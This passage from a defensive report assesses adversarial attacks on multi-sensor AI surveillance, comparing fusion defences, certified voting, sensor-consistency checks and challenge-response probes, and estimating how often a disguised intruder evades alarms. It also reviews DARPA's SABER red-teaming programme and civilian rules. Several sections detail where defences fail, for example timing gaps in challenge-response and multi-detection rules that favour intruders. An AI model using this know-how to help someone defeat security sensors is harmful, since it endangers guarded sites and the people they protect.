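where $e_i$ is the result from small network $i$ and $o_i$ is the corresponding probability. If the odd-one-out network gives a 95 per cent probability that the camera is corrupted, 95 per cent of the weight goes to the result calculated without the camera.

During training, the researchers attacked one input at a time to teach the odd-one-out network to identify the attacked input and the fusion layer to give the right answer anyway. On the KITTI driving dataset, the inputs were a camera image, a LiDAR depth map and a second depth map calculated from a pair of cameras. The table shows average precision for pedestrians on a scale from 0 to 100.

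| Fusion method | No attack | Camera picture attacked | LiDAR attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fusion | 81.5 | 10.7 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Method adapted from Kim and Ghosh | 64.2 | 15.4 | 20.6 | 24.2 |
| Adaptive weights for each input | 74.7 | 54.2 | 45.7 | 47.4 |
| Odd-one-out fusion | 79.9 | 73.9 | 71.1 | 76.8 |
| Network built without the attacked input | – | 80.1 | 79.3 | 80.5 |

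The defence recovered most of the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy on unattacked data by only 1.6 points. This is much better than the adversarial training that Wang, Wu and colleagues tried on camera–LiDAR detectors, which often sharply reduced accuracy on unattacked data. Yang and colleagues also tested their defence against white-box attacks that took it into account, a harder test than most defences in this field have faced. However, each attack took only ten steps, so a longer search might have done more damage.

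The defence was weaker on videos of people working in kitchens, where the inputs were pictures, motion and sound. An attack on any one input reduced the undefended network's accuracy at identifying the action from 30.2 per cent to zero. With the defence, accuracy under attack was 16.8 to 22.1 per cent.

These results do not transfer easily to a guarded site. Yang and colleagues edited the data digitally and corrupted only one input at a time. On a road, a printed pattern would affect both the camera picture and the stereo depth map, because both come from cameras. The method also assumes at least three inputs. If a site has only a visible and a thermal camera, it has no third sensor to show which one is wrong when they disagree.

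### Training with missing inputs

A simpler method, modality dropout, hides one sensor's data at random during training. It addresses the tendency described earlier for networks to learn mostly from the easier sensor. If engineers train a visible–thermal network with the visible picture blanked in a fifth of the examples, the network has to rely on the thermal picture in those, so the thermal half keeps learning.

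Modality dropout prepares the network for a blank input, but an attacker can supply a misleading one. Suppose a system has two cameras that each normally add 3 points for a person, and it raises an alarm when the total is above zero. If the visible camera is blank, it adds nothing, and the other camera's 3 points still trigger the alarm. If an attacker makes the visible camera contribute −4 points instead, the total is −1 and the alarm does not sound.

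Dropout would be more useful alongside a reliable way to identify the corrupted sensor, because the system could then blank that input and continue. The last row of the KITTI table suggests that this can reduce performance only slightly when the remaining sensors are good. In the kitchen videos, though, leaving out the pictures reduced accuracy at naming objects from 42.1 to 31.4 per cent, even with no attack on the remaining inputs.

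SINTRA's *Adversarial attack prevention and mitigation report* (2026) recommends randomly removing sensor data during training to imitate faults and manipulation. It also describes RADAR, a software framework that adapts to missing sensors while the system is running. The report gives no measurements of how either performs under attack.

### A guarantee from repeated voting

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's output. The proof covers adaptive attacks too, so the defence's value depends mainly on how large the limit is. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced *MMCert*, which they describe as the first certified defence for models with several kinds of input.

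MMCert runs the model on many small random samples of the data instead of the whole recording, and uses the most common answer. In one experiment, the model identified emotions from video clips with 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames. MMCert ran the model 100 times per clip, each time with a new random sample of 5 image frames and 1,000 audio frames.

An attacker who changes only a few frames will not affect most of the samples. Suppose input $i$ has $n_i$ frames, of which the attacker changes $r_i$ and MMCert samples $k_i$. The probability that a sample contains no changed frame from any input is

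$$s=\prod_i \frac{\binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i}}{\binom{n_i}{k_i}}$$

At most a share $1-s$ of the samples can change their votes. In the worst case, all of those votes move from the winner to the runner-up. Apart from tiny rounding terms, the winner is therefore safe if

$$p_A-p_B\ge 2(1-s)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of all possible samples that would vote for the winner and the runner-up. MMCert cannot test every possible sample, so it estimates cautious bounds for both from the 100 votes.

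If the attacker changes eight frames in each input, $s$ is about 0.61 and the winner needs a lead of about 78 percentage points. In more than 40 per cent of test clips, the winner had this lead and was correct. An older certified method, which sampled from all the frames mixed together, could not guarantee the answer for any clip.

With ten changed frames in each input, MMCert could guarantee none either, partly because it used only 100 votes. Even if all 100 agree, they establish only that $p_A$ is at least about 91 per cent, while the formula requires a lead of 93 percentage points. More votes would help a little, but with these sample sizes the formula cannot guarantee anything beyond 11 changed frames in each input.

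If the video runs at 30 frames a second, the allowance of eight video frames lasts about a quarter of a second, and the eight audio frames last about a third of a millisecond. An intruder wearing a printed pattern changes every frame they appear in, so the guarantee might cover a brief interruption of the video but not an attack that uses patterned clothing.

Counting pixels instead of frames does not solve this. Wang, Fu and colleagues also tested MMCert on labelling the road using a camera image and a depth map, each with 465,750 pixels. At their settings, the formula guarantees nothing once an attacker changes more than about 31 pixels in each, while a person 20 pixels wide and 50 pixels tall occupies up to 1,000.

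The method also takes a lot of computation, because each decision requires 100 runs of the model. When an attacker could change more of one input than of the other, taking fewer samples from the more exposed input gave stronger guarantees, which could help a site whose sensors are not equally easy to attack. SINTRA lists MMCert among the foundations of its work on seaports and other infrastructure, but reports no guarantees for its own sensors.

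### Checking whether the sensors agree

A consistency check tests whether the sensors' reports could describe the same scene. The simplest version compares positions. At the port of Kemi in Finland, SINTRA uses two cameras that watch the same fence from different viewpoints, along with microphones and sensors for vibration and approach. Its software projects detections onto a common map of the ground and merges those from the same event. If a camera detected something while the radar and vibration sensors detected nothing, that would prompt an investigation.

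Seismic data, sound and pictures are harder to compare because they have no common format. Roheda and colleagues trained a separate network for each sensor to convert its data into a shared set of numbers, called a hidden representation. Sensors that observe the same person should produce similar numbers. If all the sensors but one agree, and that one's numbers are far from the rest, the system treats it as damaged.

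The test used recordings from a field where people walked and vehicles drove past seismic, acoustic and imaging sensors. With all three working, the system correctly distinguished people, vehicles and empty scenes 97.8 per cent of the time. The seismic sensor, which was the best on its own, scored 93.6 per cent.

Comparing sensors with one another again requires a majority, so with three sensors this check can identify only one damaged one. Roheda and colleagues therefore added a second check, which compares each sensor's numbers with those from normal training data. It can give a different result for each sensor without a vote. The system then gives each sensor the weight

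$$w=(1-p_D)\times a$$

where $p_D$ is the estimated probability of damage and $a$ is the sensor's accuracy in training. If a seismic sensor with an accuracy of 0.94 appears 50 per cent likely to be damaged, its weight falls to 0.47. An apparently healthy acoustic sensor with an accuracy of 0.69 then has more influence.

Roheda and colleagues used random noise to simulate damage, which is an easier test than a deliberate attack. An attacker who knew the networks could search for data that misleads the system while keeping the hidden representation close enough to the others to pass:

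$$\max_{\delta}\;L(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert h_m(\delta)-h_l\rVert\le T$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to sensor $m$'s data, $L$ is the system's error, $h_m$ and $h_l$ are the representations from sensor $m$ and another sensor, and $T$ is the largest difference the check allows. Nobody seems to have published such a test against this system, but attacks of this kind have defeated other defences. SINTRA cites Carlini and Wagner's finding that several proposed defences were much weaker than expected against stronger attacks. It therefore recommends testing its own models with adaptive attacks, but reports no results.

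### Gradual errors and jointly deceived sensors

Many systems also compare each new reading with a prediction based on earlier ones. This exposes a sudden jump but may miss a gradual change. If a radar scans ten times a second and an attacker shifts a target's reported position by another 5 centimetres on each scan, no single step looks suspicious, but after 20 seconds the position is wrong by 10 metres.

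*Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) studied this problem for attackers who alter readings on their way to the computer. It found that authenticating the readings only occasionally is enough to limit the error or reveal the attacker. This holds even if the attacker knows when the authenticated readings will arrive and can alter the data from every sensor. Like signing video, authenticating readings does not help if the sensor itself measures something false.

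An attacker can also keep the sensors in agreement by deceiving them together. The clothing that Zhu, Zeng and colleagues designed for visible and thermal cameras is the clearest example at a guarded site. If both detectors miss the wearer, comparing their outputs reveals no conflict. The second camera viewpoint at Kemi might not help either, because the designers optimised the clothing to work from every side. The vibration sensor is more likely to detect the wearer, because the clothing does not mask footsteps.

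*Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an experiment in which Nashimoto and colleagues deceived three fused sensors together. The sensors measured a device's tilt. The attackers used magnetic fields and sound in a particular sequence to defeat the fusion algorithm and control its estimate. The sensors were not the kind used for surveillance, but the experiment shows that attackers can coordinate several false signals in practice.

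Some checks use a record that an intruder at the fence cannot change. At Kemi, SINTRA compares vehicle and equipment movements with the harbour's authorisation records and raises an alert if, for example, a truck leaves an area without recorded permission. This check might catch a thief who had only fooled the gate camera, provided another sensor had followed the truck, but it would miss one who had forged the permission.

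### When honest sensors disagree

Sensors can disagree even if nobody has attacked them. At night, a thermal camera may detect a person when the visible-light camera beside it records only a black image. A seismic sensor may pick up someone hidden from the cameras by a wall. Sites install a second type of sensor for these situations, but a strict consistency check would treat the useful detection as suspicious.

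Yang and colleagues measured how often this error occurs. When no input had been attacked, their odd-one-out network correctly reported that all inputs were clean 96.2 per cent of the time on KITTI, but only 66.8 per cent of the time on the kitchen videos. They attribute the difference to how much the inputs overlap. KITTI's picture and two depth maps share much of the same information, while the kitchen videos' sound, motion and pictures often contain different information.

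The differences that make sensors complementary also make their readings harder to compare. If a guarded site registered 100 harmless events a night and the same error rates applied to each event, the check would falsely report a corrupted sensor about 4 times a night with KITTI-like sensors and about 33 times with kitchen-like ones.

Fog makes the check's threshold hard to set. Suppose the positions from a radar and a camera normally differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the system reports a fault if they differ by more than 1.5 metres. In clear weather, about 0.3 per cent of comparisons between uncorrupted sensors exceed this threshold. If fog doubles the standard deviation to 1 metre, about 13 per cent do. Raising the threshold to 3 metres in fog restores the original rate, but then an attacker can shift a sensor's reading about twice as far without detection.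 Roheda and colleagues also needed different thresholds for different amounts of noise.

The system's response to a failed check matters as much as the threshold. SINTRA gives each sensor a trust score, which falls if the sensor shows signs of tampering, such as a frozen picture, a silent microphone or a repeated trigger. The system can then isolate the sensor or ignore its data.

When two sensors must both trigger to raise an alarm (an AND rule), ignoring a silenced sensor lets the other raise the alarm alone, though with more false alarms. But ignoring a working sensor has the same effect as silencing it, so an attacker could try to make a good sensor look faulty. A low trust score should therefore also alert the guards.

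SINTRA suggests that when the system finds suspicious data, it should automatically require more confidence before raising an alert. This might reduce a flood of false alarms, but it carries a similar risk. It would make the system less sensitive during an attack, and an intruder could cause the suspicious data on purpose before crossing the fence.

### Switching off the probe

Radar, LiDAR, and ultrasonic and microwave motion sensors can use the challenge-response test described earlier, in which the sensor briefly stops transmitting and checks whether it still receives a signal. The test does not depend on other sensors, but its timing has to be unpredictable.

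An attacker who cannot react in time has to guess when the sensor will go silent. If the sensor makes ten random choices between transmitting and staying silent, the chance of guessing all ten correctly is $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.1 per cent.

A faster attacker can listen for the silence and stop transmitting too. The time available is roughly

$$t=\frac{2(D-d)}{c}$$

where $D$ is the distance to the farthest object that returns an echo, $d$ is the distance to the attacker and $c$ is the speed of the signal. For an ultrasonic sensor in a room where the far wall is 5 metres away and the attacker is 3 metres away, this is about 12 milliseconds, which is plenty for electronic equipment. For a radar with an object at 50 metres and an attacker at 30, it is about 0.13 microseconds. The test should therefore be much harder to beat on a radar than on an ultrasonic sensor.

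Challenge-response detects added signals, so it cannot expose an attack that removes them. The metal boards that Zhu, Miao and colleagues put in front of a car deflected the radar's signal and transmitted nothing. The radar would therefore receive no unexpected signal during a silent period, and the attack would pass the test. A decoy that reflected the probe as a real object does would also pass, because its echoes would stop at the right time.

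A sensor can also fail the test without being attacked, because a neighbouring sensor of the same type may continue to transmit during the silence. Repeating the test at random times would help distinguish occasional interference from a persistent attack. However, the sensor cannot detect anything while it is silent, so longer or more frequent tests reduce its coverage.

Passive sensors cannot use this test, but a night camera with its own infrared lamp could perhaps do something similar by briefly dimming the lamp and checking that the picture darkens. This might expose a replayed recording but would not expose a printed pattern, which would darken with the rest of the scene.

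### Tampering and masking

Alarm equipment has long included simpler ways to detect interference. A tamper switch signals when somebody opens a sensor's housing or removes the sensor from the wall. A resistor at the sensor's end of the cable keeps a small, steady current flowing. The control panel can detect a cut cable because the current stops, and a short circuit because the current rises.

Masking means covering or blocking a sensor so that it stops detecting people while its electronics still work. Some PIR sensors check for this with an infrared transmitter and receiver beside the lens, because a card or paint over the lens changes how much light reflects back to the receiver. A camera can compare its picture with a stored one and report a fault if the view has moved, gone dark or lost most of its sharp edges.

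These checks also need to work when the alarm is off. A visitor or cleaner may cover a motion sensor during the day and come back at night, when the sensor still reports that it is working normally. If the system detects the covering immediately, staff can remove it before they set the alarm.

Masking detection has to distinguish an attack from ordinary obstruction, such as fog, which can remove sharp edges from the image, or snow or a spider's web, which can block the lens. Delaying the warning until the obstruction has lasted several minutes would avoid some nuisance alarms but might give an intruder time to cross. The site could instead send someone to inspect the sensor each time, but an attacker could exploit that by covering it repeatedly.

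Most of the attacks in the research literature do not involve opening a sensor's housing or covering the sensor. A person wearing patterned clothing, for example, does neither. The band-shaped interference that Köhler and colleagues produced with light also leaves much of the picture unchanged. Bhupathiraju and colleagues' countermeasure for heat lamps can recognise one kind of false thermal picture that a general masking alarm might miss.

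## From laboratory success rates to missed intrusions

Researchers usually measure how often attacks and defences succeed on single images, but a site's owner needs to know how often an intruder would get from the fence to the building without setting off an alarm. These two rates can differ widely, and most studies report too little to calculate the second from the first.

### Ten images of one intruder

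The clothing that Zhu, Zeng and colleagues designed for visible and thermal cameras had an average physical ASR of 71 per cent. Suppose a detector analyses one image a second, an intruder in this clothing is in view for ten seconds, and a single detection raises the alarm. If success in one image has no bearing on success in the next, the chance of evading all ten is

$$0.71^{10}\approx 0.03$$

If the clothing works either in all ten images or in none, the chance that it works in all ten is 71 per cent. The published rate is compatible with this pattern but does not establish it.

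Consecutive images look alike, so an intruder whom the detector misses in one will probably escape it in the next as well. Let $r$ be the chance of this, and let $a$ be the per-image rate. If $r$ stays the same throughout, the chance of evading $n$ images in a row is

$$a\,r^{\,n-1}$$

| Chance that a miss continues into the next image ($r$) | Evades 10 images | Evades 60 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
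| 0.71 (independent) | 3% | almost 0 |
| 0.90 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 45% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 65% | 39% |
| 1 (all or nothing) | 71% | 71% |

Anyone with the original videos could estimate $r$ by counting how often one miss follows another, but few papers report it. $r$ can matter more than the overall success rate. An attack that works in 50 per cent of images with $r=0.99$ evades detection in ten consecutive images 46 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for an attack that works in 90 per cent of images if the outcomes are independent.

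Weather and the wearer's build can also make the clothing succeed or fail across many images at once. Suppose it works in 95 per cent of images on cool evenings and 47 per cent on warm ones, and the two are equally common. The average is still 71 per cent. Even if images on the same evening are independent, the chance of evading detection in all ten images is about 60 per cent on a cool evening and almost nothing on a warm one. An intruder who picks a random evening has a 30 per cent chance, and one who waits for a cool evening doubles that chance.

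The rate could also be lower than 3 per cent. If the pattern always fails from one angle, and every intruder is seen from that angle on the way to the building, nobody gets past undetected.

### Alarms that wait for several detections

Many systems require more than one detection before raising an alarm. SINTRA reports that its video software checks each event over several frames before sending an alert, and that its fire detector requires a minimum number of positive frames within a longer sequence. It argues that this forces an attacker to sustain the deception instead of altering one frame.

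That is true of an attacker who wants a false alarm. For an intruder who wants to stay hidden, the same rule can help, because the system now tolerates some detections without reacting. With an ASR of 71 per cent and ten independent images, the intruder's chance of causing no alarm depends on the number of detections required:

| Detections required in ten images | Chance of no alarm |
| --- | --- |
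| 1 | 3% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 5 | 87% |

If an alarm requires five detections, the intruder's chance of evading it is higher than the per-image rate. If the attack either succeeds on all ten images or fails on all ten, that chance is 71 per cent under each of these rules. A tracker that keeps following someone through missed frames can make up for some of the missed detections, but it has to detect the person often enough to start a track.

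### What else moves the number

The confidence threshold can change the result as much as the disguise does. Suppose the scores of people in the clothing average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.18. At the clothing study's threshold of 0.6, the detector would miss 71 per cent of them, and at 0.4 it would miss 29 per cent. A site could choose the lower threshold, but it would have more nuisance alarms.

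Correcting for people whom the detector would have missed anyway made little difference to the clothing's result, but it matters much more with a poor detector. Suppose a detector at night misses 60 per cent of people in ordinary clothes and 71 per cent in a disguise. With the same correction, the disguise hides only

$$\frac{0.71-0.60}{1-0.60}=27.5\%$$

of the people the detector would otherwise have found. A paper that reported only the 71 per cent would make this disguise look as good as one tested against an excellent detector. For the site, the 60 per cent is the more urgent problem, since an intruder there hardly needs a disguise.

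Distance affects both the disguise and the detector. A person who is 300 pixels tall at 15 metres is 90 pixels tall at 50 metres, and a 10-centimetre patch on their clothing shrinks from about 18 pixels to 5. The pattern may stop working, but the detector may also start missing people in ordinary clothes. The clothing tests covered 2 to 15 metres. Someone who walks towards a camera from 50 metres away at 1.5 metres per second spends about 23 seconds beyond that range and 9 seconds within it, so a perimeter camera would take most of its images of them at distances the tests did not cover.

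The camera matters too. Bhupathiraju and colleagues' heat attacks, for example, worked much better on some commercial cameras than on others. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an intruder may also pass several cameras with different resolutions, settings and viewing angles. The detector can matter most, as it did when clothing designed to fool a fused detector almost never fooled separate detectors.

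A large number of images can make these rates look more certain than they are. If each video supplies $m$ images and their outcomes have correlation $\rho$, then $N$ images carry only as much information as

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the clothing study's 5,220 image pairs, about 45 from each video, are worth about 227 independent pairs. The margin of error on a rate of 71 per cent then grows from about 1 percentage point to 6.

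### The April 2026 survey

In April 2026, Dela Cruz and colleagues reviewed physical attacks on surveillance systems and concluded that scores for single images cannot show how well a system resists them. They want researchers to report whether an attack lasts over time, how it affects each kind of sensor, how well it works when the camera or distance changes, and whether anyone could plausibly carry or wear it. They would judge defences by the same criteria.

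Dela Cruz and colleagues arrange the tests in five stages. The first stage is digital tests on a single model. Next come short-range physical tests, then tests that vary the distance and camera, then tests of whether the attack succeeds against a tracker over many frames. The last stage tests visible and thermal sensors together, along with disguises that the wearer can switch on. They say that most papers cover the early stages and far fewer cover all five, but they give no count.

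The stages work better as a checklist than as a sequence, because a study can reach the last one without completing the one before it. The clothing study tested visible and thermal cameras together on real people, but it scored single images and included no tracker. The last stage also covers only cameras. No stage includes a buried seismic sensor, which could still detect an intruder whose disguise passed all five.

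Dela Cruz and colleagues warn that a system may look stable until someone switches on a disguise built into their clothing, so tests should cover the disguise both on and off. They also found that defences that work for one disguise or sensor often fail on others. They expect a site to need several partial defences and call for audits of whole systems, but their review contains no new measurements.

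### How close the evidence comes to a guarded site

Most experiments on fused sensors used driving data or software for self-driving cars. The best tests on people filmed them at short range and used detectors that anyone can download. Several teams attacked commercial cameras, including surveillance models, but usually one at a time, on a bench, in a laboratory or on a car.

| Evidence | Real sensors | Complete multi-sensor site | Attack designed to fool the AI |
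| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fused detectors on driving datasets | Recorded data | No | Yes |
| Clothing for visible and thermal cameras | Yes | No | Yes |
| Light, heat and radio attacks on commercial cameras | Yes | No | Often |
| SINTRA's system at the port of Kemi | Yes | Yes | No trials reported |
| The Gaza border in 2023 | Yes | Yes | No, mostly physical destruction |

No row has all three. There seems to be no published test in which a red team (a friendly team that plays the attacker) used adversarial machine learning against a complete multi-sensor installation. Owners and vendors have good reasons to keep such results secret, so unpublished tests may exist.

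SINTRA comes closest with its system at Kemi. It claims that the other sensors would still catch an intruder whose patterned clothing fools one camera, but it reports no attempt to cross the fence in such clothing and gives no success rate. It recommends continuous automated red-teaming, which could test the software against new attacks but would not show how a real garment affects a real vibration sensor.

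The other sensors could greatly change the result. Suppose an intruder has a 28 per cent chance of evading the cameras for ten images, and a seismic sensor independently misses 10 per cent of intruders. The chance of no alarm is about 3 per cent if either sensor alone can trigger it (OR), and about 35 per cent if both must detect the intruder (AND). Nobody has measured either figure at a real site.

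### Adding a disguise to the walk test

Walk tests already provide the relevant detection rate, per crossing rather than per image. But the procedures for nuclear sites don't include a tester wearing a disguise designed to fool a neural network.

The same person could cross a strip 6 metres wide thirty times in ordinary clothes and thirty times in the disguise. Recording what each sensor detects on every crossing would show how often the sensors fail together. At the usual test speed of 30 centimetres per second, each set of thirty crossings would take ten minutes.

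The disguise is hard to choose. A shirt designed against an old detector might fail completely and make the site look safe, even though a shirt designed against the site's own software would work. Even if the system detects all thirty crossings, the result applies only to that disguise in those conditions. If the site lowers its detection threshold to catch the disguise, it has to measure nuisance alarms again, which takes weeks of ordinary weather.

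### DARPA's SABER programme

The largest public effort to move such tests out of the laboratory is a military programme, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. Its 2025 call for proposals argues that earlier research gives only an upper bound on what attacks can achieve, because researchers often assumed that the attacker had the model's weights and could control its input exactly. They seldom asked how the attacker would get that access. Changes in light, weather, distance and viewing angle also make attacks harder in the field. DARPA's *SABER* programme page adds that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risk to battlefield systems is largely unknown.

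SABER is meant to create a red team that combines printed objects, adversarial machine learning, hacking and electronic warfare. Its programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testing has focused too much on the model and that attackers can also target sensors, data links and the surroundings.

The plan has two nine-month exercises, each with four week-long experiments. In one, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle that will probably have visible-light, thermal, LiDAR, radar and satellite-positioning sensors. In the other, it tries to make drones fail their missions. The drones will probably carry only visible-light and thermal cameras, the same pair that many guarded sites use.

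DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that the team will have to consider effects on several sensors. The exercises will also compare levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", and account for a human supervisor's decisions. That makes them more realistic than almost anything in the published literature.

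DARPA will score the red team by

$$\text{ARTE}=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

Here $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the $\theta$s are weights. If all the weights are 1, an attack that cuts performance to 30 per cent of normal, with time and cost both at 0.6, scores 0.67. One that cuts it only to 70 per cent, with both at 0.1, scores 1.11. The score therefore favours the quick, cheap methods that real attackers tend to prefer.

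It also makes the score hard for outsiders to interpret. DARPA wants ARTE to rise by 40 per cent over each exercise. The team could achieve that with the first attack, without doing more damage, by reducing its time and cost from 0.6 to about 0.39. For a guarded site, the useful result would be $P$ alone, measured for each combination of sensors.

SABER will not show whether adversarial attacks are more practical than simpler methods, because its rules exclude some of those methods. For example, the red team may hack a sensor to mislead the AI but may not take over the steering directly. DARPA also says it is interested in assessing vulnerability, not in defence, although the red team will share what it learns with the teams whose systems it attacks.

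The work has started, but no exercise results seem to be public. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. The programme lasts 24 months, and its second exercise ends in month 22. If the programme began with these contracts, that exercise will end in late 2027 or early 2028. Even then, the results may stay secret, because much of the work is classified and DARPA must approve any publication. Neither exercise involves a fixed surveillance site.

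### NIST's taxonomy and the EU AI Act

Civilian guidance describes the threat but does not measure it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of the model's life at which they happen. Under this scheme, hiding an intruder is an attack on integrity, because the system gives a wrong answer, while flooding the control room with false alarms is closer to an attack on availability. A site could use these categories to check its tests for gaps. But the taxonomy is voluntary and has no pass mark and no test procedure for alarms.

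Article 15 of the EU AI Act will legally require high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. It names data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate, but it sets no maximum success rate for an attacker. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

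Whether a security system counts as high-risk depends on its use. High-risk uses include remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and detecting people for border control. They also include safety components in the running of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. An intrusion alarm at a power station might qualify as a safety component, because the Act's introductory text describes these as systems that protect the physical integrity of infrastructure. A camera that only detects people at a warehouse fence probably does not qualify, and seaports are not on the infrastructure list. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 15 will not cover many of the sites that face the most capable attackers.
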